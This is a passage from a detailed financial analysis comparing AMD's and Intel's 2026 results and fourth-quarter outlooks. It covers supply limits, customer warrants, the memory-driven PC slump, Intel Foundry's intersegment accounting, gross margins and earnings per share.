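AMD depends on many of the same scarce materials. It must buy wafers and advanced packaging from TSMC, substrates from suppliers that serve the whole industry, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips beside an accelerator that supply it with data.

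Reports of AMD's earnings call disagree about how tight its supply is. Wheatley wrote that Su said AMD had no problems like Intel's. 东方财富网 reported that AMD's management acknowledged demand exceeded supply, and listed wafers, substrates, HBM and packaging as limits on growth. Kovar's account helps explain the difference. When an analyst asked whether AMD could sell more if it had more components, Su described her work with suppliers and her confidence in future growth without answering yes or no.

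AMD is probably short of supply too, but has secured enough for the growth it has forecast. A company can grow by 50% in a quarter without meeting all of its demand. Su said AMD had obtained more supply since August, and in October she visited TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan.

AMD benefits here from using outside factories, because Intel's yield problem and the explosion at Fab 28 both affect factories that Intel owns and can't quickly replace. But AMD relies heavily on TSMC, and an accident there could hurt AMD's sales far more than the explosion hurt Intel's.

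Customers also need buildings with enough power and cooling before they can use thousands of Helios racks, a constraint that hardly affects the sale of a single server CPU. When asked about financing and land for the next year's deployments, Su said AMD plans them jointly with its customers and that "we know where the GPUs are going".

### Shares of the server CPU market

Intel made 65.9% of the x86 processors sold in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mercury Research figures cited by TechRadar. This unit share includes PC chips, which far outnumber server chips, so it is a poor measure of Intel's position in servers. AMD has had a larger share of server revenue than of server units because it sells many expensive processors with high core counts.

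The companies' own figures allow a rough estimate of their shares of server CPU revenue. In the third quarter, AMD's server CPUs brought in at least $4.3 billion and Intel's at most $7.3 billion, so AMD had at least 37% of the combined total. If AMD's server CPU revenue reaches the upper limit of $6.4 billion in the fourth quarter and DCAI's revenue is $7.9 billion, AMD's share would be about 45%, or somewhat higher excluding Intel's custom chips.

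AMD's server CPU revenue more than doubled over the year while Intel's entire DCAI segment grew 78%, and Su said that AMD had gained revenue share. Part of that gain may have come from orders that Intel was turning away because it couldn't fill them.

AMD also estimates that a rack of its largest Venice processors holds about two-thirds more cores than a rack of Intel's Xeon 6980P processors using the same power. More cores let a rack run more agents at once. But the estimate leaves out the newer Xeon 6990E+, which AMD includes in another comparison in the same announcement.

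Shares of the x86 market also overstate both companies' positions in server CPUs, because they exclude chips based on the rival Arm architecture. Cloud companies design their own Arm-based server CPUs, and Nvidia sells one called Vera. Intel and AMD can both grow quickly and still lose share of the overall server CPU market to these chips.

### Warrants and investments in customers

Some investors question how much of AMD's accelerator revenue reflects ordinary demand, because AMD has given some of its largest customers a financial reason to buy. In October 2025 it granted OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, and it gave Meta a similar one in February 2026. The two companies can use their warrants in stages, as their purchases grow and AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

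In effect, the customer gets a discount, which AMD's shareholders bear by owning a smaller part of the company. US accounting rules generally require a company that gives a customer shares or warrants to deduct their value from revenue, as it would a discount, unless the customer provides a separate product or service in return. The company measures that value on the day it grants the warrants and deducts it as it delivers the goods.

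Suppose a customer pays $10 billion for racks and earns warrants that were worth $1 billion when the supplier granted them. The supplier receives $10 billion in cash but reports $9 billion of revenue. If the supplier's share price later rises and the warrants become worth $3 billion, its revenue is still $9 billion. The extra $2 billion may appear as a loss further down the income statement, or not at all, depending on how the supplier has to classify the warrants.

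AMD's reply to the concern was about this later stage. According to 东方财富网, the company said that customer warrants caused a large non-cash fair-value adjustment, which affected GAAP profit but not non-GAAP earnings or free cash flow. This doesn't show how much AMD deducted from revenue. But under the general rule, its reported sales and the $17 billion forecast should already be net of the warrant discount, which would make AMD's revenue lower than the amount its customers pay.

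Part of the objection still holds. Readers can't tell from the accounts how many racks OpenAI or Meta would have ordered without the warrants. AMD's shares have also risen a long way since October 2025, so the deduction, which is based on the warrants' value at the grant date, may be much smaller than what shareholders eventually give up.

AMD's investments in its customers don't reduce its revenue if it pays a fair price for the shares, because it exchanges cash for an asset of equal value. In late October, AMD agreed to buy $1 billion of Meta's shares, in the same week that Meta said its first Helios racks were running. AMD has also committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic. Critics call such deals circular because the customer can spend the money on the investor's products.

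The Meta investment is too small to account for AMD's lead over Intel in fourth-quarter guidance. If Meta spent the entire $1 billion on AMD products that quarter, and would otherwise have bought none, AMD's revenue without the deal would be $16 billion, still above the midpoint of Intel's outlook. Meta is also one of the world's most profitable companies and has little need for AMD's money to buy racks.

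AMD's $5 billion commitment to Anthropic is a better reason to doubt AMD's sales over the next few years than its revenue this quarter. Subtracting the $5 billion from AMD's forecast would put it far below Intel's, but that would make sense only if AMD paid the full amount and Anthropic spent it all on AMD products within the quarter. Anthropic's order of up to 2 gigawatts will take much longer than that to deliver.

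## PC and gaming sales during the memory shortage

AI spending raises both companies' data center sales but lowers their PC sales, because AI data centers and PCs need the same memory chips. Intel loses more than AMD, mainly because PC processors bring in about half of Intel's revenue and less than a quarter of AMD's.

### How AI made PCs more expensive

A PC keeps its open programs in DRAM chips and its files in flash memory chips. AI servers need large amounts of both, and the high-bandwidth memory in AI systems is made of DRAM. Memory makers can't use the same silicon wafer for both AI products and PC memory.

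Kobie (2026), in *Gartner*, cited an estimate that AI would use a fifth of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026. The market research firm IDC has a higher figure for a broader category, with supply agreements and locked-in AI orders taking about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

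A fifth can upset the whole market because new memory factories take years to build. Until they open, supply can grow only slowly, so prices rise until some buyers drop out. 华尔街见闻's *英特尔：PC先塌，代工仍“稍后再说* (2026) pointed out that data center operators will pay more for the same chip. PC buyers therefore do most of the cutting back.

The market research firm Gartner found that DRAM costs rose fivefold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and that PC makers passed the increase on to customers. If a $700 laptop contains $50 of memory, a fivefold increase raises the cost of that memory to $250, and the manufacturer has to charge $900 to earn the same amount on each laptop. Many people whose old PC still works will wait to replace it.

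PC shipments then fell sharply. Gartner counted 55.4 million PCs in the third quarter, 22.4% fewer than a year earlier. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) gives a total of 62.7 million, down 20.1%. The two firms don't count exactly the same machines, so their percentages are easier to compare than their totals. EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026) puts research firms' estimates of the decline at 21% to 22.4%, a range that excludes IDC's 20.1%.

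The third-quarter decline in PC shipments was the worst IDC has recorded for that quarter, and shipments from Lenovo, Dell and HP, the three largest PC makers, fell by more than 20%, according to a PCMag report quoted in Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026). The decline steepened suddenly from the second quarter, when IDC measured a fall of only 3.8% and Counterpoint Research measured 4%.

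### Why processor sales can fall faster than PC sales

Intel sells processors to PC makers, which ship finished PCs to shops and distributors. All of these companies keep some stock. When people buy fewer PCs, the companies need less stock, so for a while each one orders even less than it sells.

Suppose a PC maker sells 100 PCs a quarter and keeps 50 spare processors, enough for half a quarter. Its sales then fall 10%, and it decides to keep only enough spares for 40% of a quarter.

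| Quarter | PCs sold | Processors in stock at the end | Processors bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| During the slowdown | 90 | 36 | 76 |
| Afterwards | 90 | 36 | 90 |

During the slowdown, the company needs 90 processors but takes 14 from its stock and buys only 76, so a 10% fall in PC sales becomes a 24% fall in processor sales. A quarter later, its purchases rise to 90, although its own sales haven't recovered.

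Martin reported that Lip-Bu Tan said on Intel's earnings call that the PC correction had sped up over the previous two months because PC makers were "aggressively managing inventory to match the softer sell-through" (sales to final customers).

The research firms disagree about how much inventory contributed to the third-quarter fall. IDC's Jitesh Ubrani said PC makers and shops had stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price increases, and that shops now worried about having too many PCs. Gartner's Namrata Banerjee attributed the fall to higher prices, scarce components and a shift toward more expensive models "rather than excess inventory".

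The timing supports at least part of IDC's account. Third-quarter shipments are normally higher than second-quarter shipments, but this year they were 9.1% lower, as we would expect if shops were still selling PCs they had bought in the spring. Prices clearly matter too, because shops would have sold those PCs quickly if people had kept buying at the old rate.

The disagreement matters for Intel because orders will recover once PC makers and shops have used up their extra stock, unless high prices are the main problem, in which case orders will stay low until memory gets cheaper.

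### What Intel expects

Third-quarter revenue at CCPG, Intel's PC segment, fell 5% from a year earlier and 9% from the second quarter. 华尔街见闻 reported that this was below Intel's expectations. Analysts had expected revenue to be roughly the same as in the second quarter.

The 5% fall is much smaller than the fall of 20% or more in PC shipments. One likely reason is that PC makers used their scarce memory in more expensive models, which tend to have more expensive processors. They may also have kept buying processors faster than they built PCs, which would leave them with a surplus to use up. Intel's revenue alone isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

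Intel expects client sales in the fourth quarter to fall by more than 20% from the third, a drop of at least $1.6 billion. Zinsner expects PC makers to keep reducing their inventories until at least the first quarter of 2027, and the wider slowdown to last through at least the first half of that year. Tan said the slump would persist until memory availability and prices "begin to normalize".

Intel estimates that the number of PCs sold worldwide will fall by about 12% in 2026, with a drop of more than 20% in the second half, and by about another 10% in 2027. IDC's December forecast is for shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall further in 2027.

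IDC's forecast can be used to estimate how much of Intel's expected decline comes from falling PC shipments. IDC's figures show that shipments did not fall year over year in the first quarter, but fell 3.8% in the second and 20.1% in the third. For the full year to be down 14%, fourth-quarter shipments have to fall by about 30%. The exact figure depends on shipments in each quarter of 2025 and on rounding in the forecast.

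PC makers usually ship about as many PCs in the fourth quarter as in the third. If they did so in 2025, a 30% year-over-year fall in the fourth quarter of 2026 would put shipments about 12% below the third quarter's. Based on Intel's own estimate for the year, shipments would fall only about 5% from the third quarter to the fourth.

Intel's client sales would therefore fall much faster than PC shipments under either forecast. Inventory cuts by PC makers are the most likely reason, and Intel could recover that part of the lost revenue during 2027 even if the PC market stayed weak.

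The rest of the lost sales may take much longer to return. Intel doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease in 2027, and the memory maker SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). The bank Morgan Stanley estimated that continued weakness in PCs would cut analysts' revenue forecasts for Intel by $3 billion to $4 billion, 华尔街见闻 reported. That estimate must cover more than the fourth quarter, because Intel's total revenue forecast for the quarter was only about $1.6 billion below consensus.

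### AMD's PC and gaming sales

AMD's PC processor revenue rose 7% year over year to $2.9 billion in the third quarter, while the PC market shrank by a fifth. AMD attributed the increase mainly to Ryzen mobile processors, which go into laptops and mini PCs. Its desktop processors didn't contribute to the growth.

AMD's gaming revenue fell 40%, to $773 million. Sales fell for both Radeon graphics cards and semi-custom chips, which together make up most of AMD's gaming products. AMD designs each semi-custom chip for a particular customer's device, such as Sony's PlayStation 5, Microsoft's Xbox Series X and S, or a handheld gaming PC like Valve's Steam Deck.

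Memory costs have also raised the prices of consoles and graphics cards, but they may not account for the whole 40%. The PlayStation 5 and the current Xbox went on sale in November 2020, and console sales normally decline at that age.

AMD's gaming revenue fell by about $0.5 billion from a year earlier, while its PC processor revenue grew by only about $0.2 billion. The Client and Gaming segment's revenue therefore fell 8%. Its operating income fell 34%, from $867 million to $573 million, according to Blackwood.

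AMD expects the slowdown to reach its PC business too. Su linked the slower PC sales to higher prices, and she expects consumers to be especially sensitive to them. Hu expects PC and gaming sales to fall by more than 20%, about the same percentage as Intel forecasts for client sales.

AMD is planning for the PC market to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, close to Intel's estimate of 10%. It expects its own sales to do better than the market because of new Ryzen processors and more sales to businesses. AMD outgrew the PC market by a wide margin in the third quarter, although companies often make such predictions at the start of a downturn.

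### The same percentage fall costs Intel more

CCPG made up 49% of Intel's third-quarter revenue, and PC processors made up 22% of AMD's. The table shows how much each company would lose if those revenues fell by the same percentage.

| Based on third-quarter revenue | Intel (CCPG) | AMD (PC processors) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Share of company revenue | 49% | 22% |
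| Cost of a 10% fall | $0.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Cost of a 20% fall | $1.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| A 20% fall as a share of company revenue | 9.8% | 4.4% |

Each 1% drop in PC sales costs Intel about $81 million in revenue and AMD about $29 million. CCPG's revenue also includes some sales of chips for robots and other machines, so the table slightly overstates Intel's dependence on PCs.

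The memory shortage also affects consoles, so AMD's side of the comparison should include gaming. This raises AMD's share to 28% and the cost of a 20% fall to $0.7 billion, still less than half of Intel's loss.

Intel's fall would have contributed $1.6 billion to AMD's expected lead if AMD's PC and gaming sales had stayed flat in the fourth quarter. But Hu forecasts that AMD's sales will fall by at least $0.7 billion, which reduces the net contribution to about $0.9 billion.

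In the third quarter of 2025, PC chips made up about 62% of Intel's revenue and 30% of AMD's. Both percentages have since fallen, mostly because data center sales grew quickly.

### Whether Intel is losing PC customers to AMD

An investor could reasonably suspect that Intel is losing PC customers to AMD and using the memory shortage as an excuse, since Intel's managers have an obvious reason to blame a problem that affects the whole industry.

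The two companies' PC revenues are a more direct test than Mercury Research's unit share for the second quarter, which is inconclusive because it combines PC and server chips and predates the worst of the slowdown.

In the third quarter of 2025, Intel's client revenue was about $8.5 billion and AMD's was about $2.8 billion, so AMD had 24% of the combined total. A year later it had 27%. If Intel had kept its earlier share, its client revenue would have been about $0.25 billion higher. AMD's gains therefore account for more than half of the roughly $0.43 billion year-over-year decline in Intel's client revenue.

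The suspicion is therefore partly right about the past year but much less so about the fourth quarter, when the expected fall is nearly four times as large and AMD also expects a steep fall.

Hu's forecast combines PCs with gaming, so AMD could still gain some PC share. Console makers buy many of their chips before the holiday season, so AMD's gaming sales may drop further than its PC sales. If gaming revenue halved and the combined total fell by 20%, AMD's PC revenue would fall by only 12%, and its share of the two companies' PC revenue would rise to almost 29%. Even so, the loss of share would cost Intel only about $0.2 billion of the $1.6 billion.

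*Intel Earnings* (Colello, 2026), an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, also tied Intel's weak outlook to memory prices and a drop in PC unit sales. On the call, Zinsner said that most of the gap between Intel's forecast and consensus came from PCs, not the factory accident in Israel.

These revenue figures can't show whether Intel and AMD are both losing market share to PCs with Arm processors, such as Apple's Macs. But shipments from the three largest PC makers, which sell mostly x86 machines, fell by more than 20%, so Intel would have had a poor quarter even if no customers had switched to Arm.

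### Whether Intel is moving capacity to server chips

Another possibility is that Intel is making fewer PC processors on purpose. Demand for its Xeon server processors exceeds supply, so shifting production from PC to server processors would make sense where the same equipment can make both.

Tan, however, said PC makers were reducing their processor stocks because fewer people were buying PCs. If Intel had held back PC processors that customers wanted, PC makers would be short of them and trying to build up their stocks. A decision about Intel's factories also couldn't explain why AMD, whose chips TSMC makes, expects a similar fall.

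Intel expects its total revenue to fall by about $1 billion, which is also inconsistent with a shift of capacity from PC to server processors. A wafer of server processors usually sells for more than a wafer of PC processors, so the shift should raise total revenue.

Weak PC demand could still free some equipment for Xeon production, especially from now on. That wouldn't solve Intel's supply problem quickly, because idle capacity on other processes can't raise Intel 3 yields or relieve the substrate shortage.

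## Intel's foundry and product businesses compared with AMD

When PC sales fall, AMD can cut any TSMC chip orders it hasn't already committed to, while most of Intel's factory costs stay the same. This has little effect on how their revenues compare, but a large effect on how their profits compare. Intel's accounts are also harder to read because its factories' main customer is Intel itself.

### How a chip passes through Intel's accounts

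Since 2024, Intel has reported its factories as a separate segment, Intel Foundry. Foundry charges the product segments, DCAI and CCPG, for making their chips, at prices meant to resemble an outside manufacturer's.

In a hypothetical example, Foundry spends $400 making a Xeon processor and charges DCAI $300 for it, and DCAI sells it to a server maker for $1,000. Foundry records revenue of $300 and DCAI records $1,000, but only the server maker's $1,000 came from outside Intel. Intel subtracts the internal $300 from both revenue and costs to get its company-wide totals.

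| One Xeon processor | Intel Foundry | DCAI | Elimination | Intel's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $300 | $1,000 | −$300 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the chip | $400 | $300 | −$300 | $400 |
| Gross profit | −$100 | $700 | $0 | $600 |

If AMD pays TSMC $300 for a similar chip and also sells it for $1,000, AMD's revenue is $1,000 and its gross profit is $700. The $300 counts as revenue only in TSMC's accounts, so AMD has no intersegment revenue to eliminate.

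Both companies report $1,000 of revenue for the chip, so their total revenues are comparable. Intel makes $100 less gross profit because it bears its factory's loss. If Foundry could produce the chip for $200, Intel's gross profit would be $800 and AMD's would still be $700, since the price AMD pays includes TSMC's profit. Owning a factory can therefore raise or lower a company's profit, depending on the factory's costs.

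### The third-quarter sum

Intel's total for the third quarter adds up in the same way.

| Third quarter 2026 | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Intel Products (DCAI and CCPG) | $15.4 billion |
| Intel Foundry | $6.7 billion |
| Other businesses | $0.7 billion |
| Intersegment eliminations | −$6.3 billion |
| **Intel's total revenue** | **$16.5 billion** |

Foundry's sales to outside customers were $411 million, according to 권 (2026) in *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목*. The other $6.3 billion of its revenue came from inside Intel, which matches the eliminations. The second quarter was similar. Intel reported Foundry revenue of $5.8 billion and eliminations of $5.5 billion, and outside customers accounted for $293 million.

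Intel's third-quarter revenue was $16.5 billion, $5.6 billion less than the $22.1 billion total for Intel Products and Foundry. Adding the two businesses' revenue together is a common mistake, and doing so with the fourth-quarter estimates would make it look as though Intel will stay well ahead of AMD.

Subtracting Foundry's $6.7 billion from Intel's $16.5 billion total also fails to isolate the product business's revenue. It gives $9.8 billion instead of the correct $15.4 billion, because the total already excludes nearly all of Foundry's revenue.

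### Why Foundry's revenue rose 58%

Intel Foundry's revenue grew by 58% in a year, from about $4.2 billion to $6.7 billion. Most of the $2.5 billion increase came from Intel's own orders. Outside customers accounted for at most a sixth of it, even assuming Foundry had none a year earlier.

Many of those orders were for chips made with 18A, Intel's newest manufacturing process in volume production. Intel's chief executive and finance chief said in July that 18A output rose by more than 50% from the first quarter to the second (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). 18A chips accounted for less than 5% of Intel's PC processor revenue in the first quarter and about one-third in the third quarter, 권 reported.

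TSMC made the main part of many of Intel's previous PC processors. When Intel replaces one of them with an 18A chip, Foundry gains a sale even if CCPG sells no more processors. That helps explain how Foundry could grow so fast in a year when Intel's PC revenue fell 5%. Growing demand for Xeons also brought Foundry more work.

Outside sales rose by $118 million from the second quarter, but 권 noted that some of the revenue came from one-off customer programs. Some of it may also not be new business, because any chips that Intel's factories still make for Altera have counted as outside sales since Intel sold its majority stake in September 2025.

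Intel's outlook covers revenue, gross margin and earnings for the whole company and doesn't include a separate forecast for Foundry. Growth in Foundry's internal sales wouldn't change the company's revenue forecast of $15 billion to $16 billion. If Foundry's sales to outside customers fell back to their second-quarter level, Intel would lose only about $0.1 billion of revenue.

### Foundry's losses

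Intel's foundry business lost $1.9 billion before interest and tax in the third quarter, or about 28 cents for every dollar of its revenue. The loss has shrunk each quarter this year, from about $2.5 billion in the first and $2.1 billion in the second.

Intel's DCAI and CCPG product segments made a combined operating profit of $5.3 billion in the third quarter, compared with a non-GAAP operating profit of $3.9 billion for all of AMD. DCAI made $3.0 billion, or 42% of its revenue, and CCPG made $2.3 billion, or 28% of its revenue.

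The profits of Intel's product segments depend on the prices Foundry charges them, so they don't show that Intel is more profitable than AMD apart from its factories. If Foundry had raised those prices by 30%, it would have roughly broken even, and the product segments' combined profit would have fallen to $3.4 billion. Intel's total profit would not have changed.

A fair comparison of profits has to include Foundry's loss. Blackwood gives Intel's non-GAAP operating margin as 19.6%, which implies an operating profit of about $3.2 billion, less than AMD's.

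Intel's foundry cut the cost of making chips on 18A by about 40% between the first and third quarters, and on Intel 3, the process behind most of Intel's current Xeons, by about 15%. Intel hasn't disclosed 18A's starting cost, so the 40% drop doesn't show how close the process is to making money. Hsiao (2026) judged in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that the savings were reaching Intel's products and its foundry business at different speeds, and that work on product margins was unfinished.

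Foundry's loss shrank by $236 million from the second quarter to the third. If it kept shrinking by that amount each quarter, Foundry would break even in about eight quarters, in the second half of 2028. Progress is unlikely to be that steady, and the factory shutdown and the fall in PC orders could interrupt it in the fourth quarter.

### Which revenues to compare

AMD's total is $1.5 billion higher than Intel's. Both totals count only sales to outside customers, so comparing them is the right way to see which company sells more.

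AMD has no foundry business, so comparing it with Intel Products alone makes sense if the question is which company sells more chips of its own design. This leaves out the chips Intel makes for others. If DCAI brings in $8.4 billion and CCPG $6.5 billion, Intel Products would have revenue of $14.9 billion, and AMD's lead would be $2.1 billion.

The $14.9 billion figure for Intel Products is probably a little high because it assumes that Intel's outside foundry sales and smaller businesses will shrink by about half. If they hold steady instead, Intel Products comes to $14.4 billion, which is $2.6 billion below AMD's $17 billion guidance.

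The Products figure excludes Intel's other businesses as well as Foundry. Most of their revenue comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems for cars. AMD's total includes its Embedded segment, which also sells chips to carmakers, so leaving Mobileye out of Intel's figure favors AMD.

One way to correct this is to subtract only Intel's outside foundry sales, which keeps Mobileye in the comparison. The other is to remove Embedded from AMD's side too. The table assumes that Embedded's revenue stays at $1.1 billion.

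| Fourth-quarter 2026 revenue, in billions of dollars | Intel | AMD | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total against total | 15.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| Intel without outside foundry sales, against AMD's total | 15.1 to 15.2 | 17.0 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Intel Products against AMD's total | 14.4 to 14.9 | 17.0 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| Intel Products against AMD without Embedded | 14.4 to 14.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

The last comparison is slightly unfair to AMD. About 10% of CCPG's second-quarter revenue came from what Intel calls edge products, such as chips for robots and industrial machines. Some of these resemble AMD's Embedded chips, which the comparison excludes.

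AMD leads in all four comparisons, so the choice among them affects only the size of its lead. The totals are the best default because both companies will report them directly, while the other comparisons depend on estimates for individual business lines.

AMD's fourth-quarter revenue would also exceed that of Intel Products alone for the first time. In the third quarter, Intel Products had $2.0 billion more revenue than all of AMD. In the first quarter, Intel Products had revenue of about $12.8 billion, judging by the growth rates Intel gave in July, compared with AMD's $10.3 billion.

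### Gross profit

Intel forecasts a non-GAAP gross margin of 38.0% for the fourth quarter, and AMD forecasts about 55%. At the midpoints of their revenue forecasts, those margins would result in gross profit of about $5.9 billion for Intel and about $9.4 billion for AMD.

AMD is expected to lead Intel by $3.5 billion in gross profit, more than twice its lead in revenue. About $0.8 billion of that comes from AMD's higher revenue and about $2.6 billion from its higher margin. At a 38% margin, Intel would need nearly $25 billion in revenue to match AMD's gross profit.

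AMD's gross profit was already slightly higher than Intel's in the third quarter, although Intel sold $3.1 billion more. Under GAAP, Intel made a gross profit of $7.1 billion at a 43.0% margin, and AMD made $7.2 billion at a 54% margin. AMD's non-GAAP margin of 56% works out to about $7.5 billion.

Intel's non-GAAP gross profit for the third quarter of 2026 has to be estimated from its GAAP gross margin. Its non-GAAP margin was 1.8 points higher than its GAAP margin in the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and 1.4 points higher in the second quarter of 2026. A similar difference would put its non-GAAP margin for the third quarter of 2026 between 44.4% and 44.8%, and its gross profit between $7.3 billion and $7.4 billion.

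| | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Third-quarter gross profit, GAAP | $7.1 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Third-quarter gross profit, non-GAAP | $7.3–7.4 billion (estimate) | $7.5 billion |
| Fourth-quarter revenue (midpoint) | $15.5 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Fourth-quarter gross profit, non-GAAP (forecast) | $5.9 billion | $9.4 billion |

AMD's margin is also expected to fall, from 56% to about 55%. This is probably because Helios racks contain a lot of memory and other parts that AMD buys from suppliers, so AMD keeps a smaller share of each dollar of rack sales. The lower margin reduces gross profit far less than the additional $3.6 billion in sales increases it.

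### Why Intel's margin is falling

Intel's GAAP margin is expected to drop 5.9 points, from 43.0% to 37.1%. The non-GAAP drop is probably between 6 and 7 points. 全天候科技's *英特尔暴跌！Q4指引远逊预期，以色列工厂爆炸，PC需求疲软，AI芯片供应受限* (2026) implies a drop of only 5 points because it compares a GAAP margin of 43% with a non-GAAP margin of 38%.

Zinsner told Reuters that the shutdown in Israel lowers Intel's expected gross margin by about 2 points (박, 2026, *인텔, 실적 선방에도 시간외 23% 급락…공장사고·PC 부진에 발목*). Without it, Intel would have expected a non-GAAP gross margin of about 40% on revenue of $15.8 billion, or a gross profit of $6.3 billion. The actual forecast is $0.4 billion lower.

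The lost gross profit is larger than the $0.3 billion of lost revenue, so selling fewer chips can't explain all of it, even if Intel saved nothing on the chips it didn't make. The shutdown must also have added costs, likely including ruined wafers. When Intel gave the forecast, it was still checking which unfinished wafers in the factory it could use.

The remaining 4 points or so are harder to explain. At the midpoint, Intel expects revenue to fall by $1.0 billion, but its GAAP margin implies that the cost of the products it sells will rise by about $0.3 billion, or about $0.2 billion without the shutdown. Fixed factory costs would explain why costs don't fall with sales, but not why they rise.

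The shift from PC chips to server chips should have helped, because DCAI has a higher margin than CCPG, but Intel can't supply all the server chips its customers want. Bloomberg, as relayed by 凤凰网's *内存涨价、工厂爆炸，英特尔业绩不及预期股价暴跌23%* (2026), attributed the weak outlook to PC demand and supply problems with high-margin data center parts.

Several other causes are plausible, though Intel didn't quantify them in its outlook. Intel may have to write down the value of PC chips it can't sell soon, and inventory charges reduced CCPG's profit in the second quarter. If some of its PC production lines are partly idle, accounting rules can require Intel to record the cost of the unused capacity immediately. Chips made on 18A are also a growing share of its sales, and a new process usually costs more per working chip than a mature one.

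Intel expects a non-GAAP gross margin of 38.0% in the fourth quarter of 2026, almost the same as the 37.9% it reported a year earlier. Its revenue would be 13% higher, so its gross profit would still grow.

### Earnings per share

Intel's fourth-quarter forecast of $0.25 per share on a non-GAAP basis isn't directly comparable with the $2.09 AMD earned in the third quarter, because Intel has more than three times as many shares outstanding. That quarter, AMD earned four times as much per share as Intel, but its total non-GAAP profit of $3.5 billion was only about a quarter higher than Intel's $2.8 billion.

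Intel has about 5.5 billion shares, so its earnings-per-share forecast implies a total profit of roughly $1.4 billion, half of what it earned in the third quarter. AMD did not forecast earnings per share, but Jean Hu expects earnings growth to accelerate. If AMD only repeated its third-quarter profit, it would still earn about $2 billion more than Intel.

Intel had higher GAAP net income than AMD in the third quarter, $3.3 billion compared with $2.4 billion, although AMD made more from its operations. A $1.1 billion increase in the value of warrants held by its customers reduced AMD's net income. Intel's net income was higher than its operating profit of about $2.5 billion, so gains from outside its ordinary business must have added to it.

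Intel's GAAP earnings have swung widely in 2026. Its $11.0 billion loss in the second quarter came mostly from shares it has set aside for the US Department of Commerce under an agreement to make chips for the government. When Intel's share price rises, those shares become more valuable and Intel records a loss. Losses on the shares totaled $13.6 billion in the first half of the year.

Some of Intel's GAAP profit also goes to outside investors who own parts of its subsidiaries. In July, Intel expected their share to be about $250 million in the fourth quarter, or nearly 5 cents per Intel share. Intel now forecasts GAAP earnings of 10 cents per share for its own shareholders.

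### Whether owning factories helps

In July, Tan said the chip industry faced "one of the most severe supply constraints in its history", with shortages of advanced wafers, memory and substrates. He counted Intel's factory network among the company's three main strategic assets. AMD has to compete with Nvidia, Apple and many others for TSMC's advanced wafers, whereas Intel decides what its own factories make.

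Intel's server sales give this argument some support. Zinsner said in October that DCAI's revenue for 2026 was on course to be about $10 billion higher than Intel had expected at the start of the year. Without its own factories, Intel would have had to find the extra chips in a market already short of wafers.

AMD has no factories, yet its data center sales grew faster than Intel's during the same shortage. Intel's factories let it control its production plans, but it still didn't have enough Xeons, and the factories can't make up for a shortage of substrates.

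If TSMC made all of Intel's Xeons, Intel would compete with AMD for many of the same wafers, and both companies might get fewer server chips than they do now. AMD's success therefore doesn't prove that Intel would do better without factories, and AMD may also benefit from Intel having them.

The main argument against owning factories is financial. At the end of June, Intel had $105.7 billion of property, plant and equipment. Depreciation, which spreads the price of these assets over the years Intel uses them, was $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. AMD also helps pay for TSMC's equipment through wafer prices, but it shares that cost with TSMC's other customers and can buy fewer wafers when demand falls.

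In October, Intel said it expected to spend about $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and much more in 2027. 全天候科技 described the 2026 figure as an increase from a July forecast of $18 billion, but Tan and Zinsner had already said in July that it would be more than $20 billion.

박 reported that Intel doesn't expect positive cash flow this year. This must mean cash flow after investment, because Intel's operations brought in about $13 billion in the first nine months. Selling new shares helps cover the shortfall. Blackwood put the proceeds of the August share sale at $23 billion, more than the $20 billion in some reports, perhaps because the banks handling the sale used an option to buy extra shares. The sale left existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

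A shortage benefits companies with working factories, but starting to build new ones is risky because the shortage may end before they open. Tan and Zinsner expect the shortages to last for the foreseeable future, but the PC slump shows that demand can change faster than a company can adjust its factories. The slump doesn't affect all of Intel's production equally. One of its cheaper PC processors, made on 18A, was sold out in October, so any idle equipment is more likely to belong to other processes.

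Outside customers could help cover the cost of Intel's factories. Tan said in October that two strategically important customers were interested in 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. Intel has given some potential customers a nearly final design kit for 14A, its next process. It plans to start trial production of 14A in 2027 and high-volume production in 2028.

Customers may start using Intel's packaging, which joins several chips into one product, sooner than that. Intel has a growing backlog of orders for its EMIB-T packaging and expects customers to increase production with it in 2027. In November, Intel (2026) announced a wider collaboration with Microsoft that includes advanced packaging.

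None of this is likely to add much to Intel's fourth-quarter revenue. Blackwood pointed out that Intel didn't name a new high-volume customer for 14A in its October results. Analysts were already divided in July, most sharply over the unprofitable foundry business, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Intel's blowout quarter wins over the bulls*.

If Foundry made 50 cents of profit on each additional dollar of outside sales, a generous assumption, it would need another $3.8 billion of such sales every quarter to eliminate its loss, about nine times what outside customers bought in the third quarter. Much of the improvement will therefore probably have to come from lower costs on Intel's own chips.

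## Whether the forecasts are likely to hold

Intel's revenue exceeded the midpoint of its guidance in each of the past four quarters, by more than 11% in two of them. Exceeding the midpoint by that much again would take its fourth-quarter revenue above $17 billion. But AMD also tends to exceed its forecasts, so its revenue is still likely to be higher than Intel's.

### What each company forecast and what it sold

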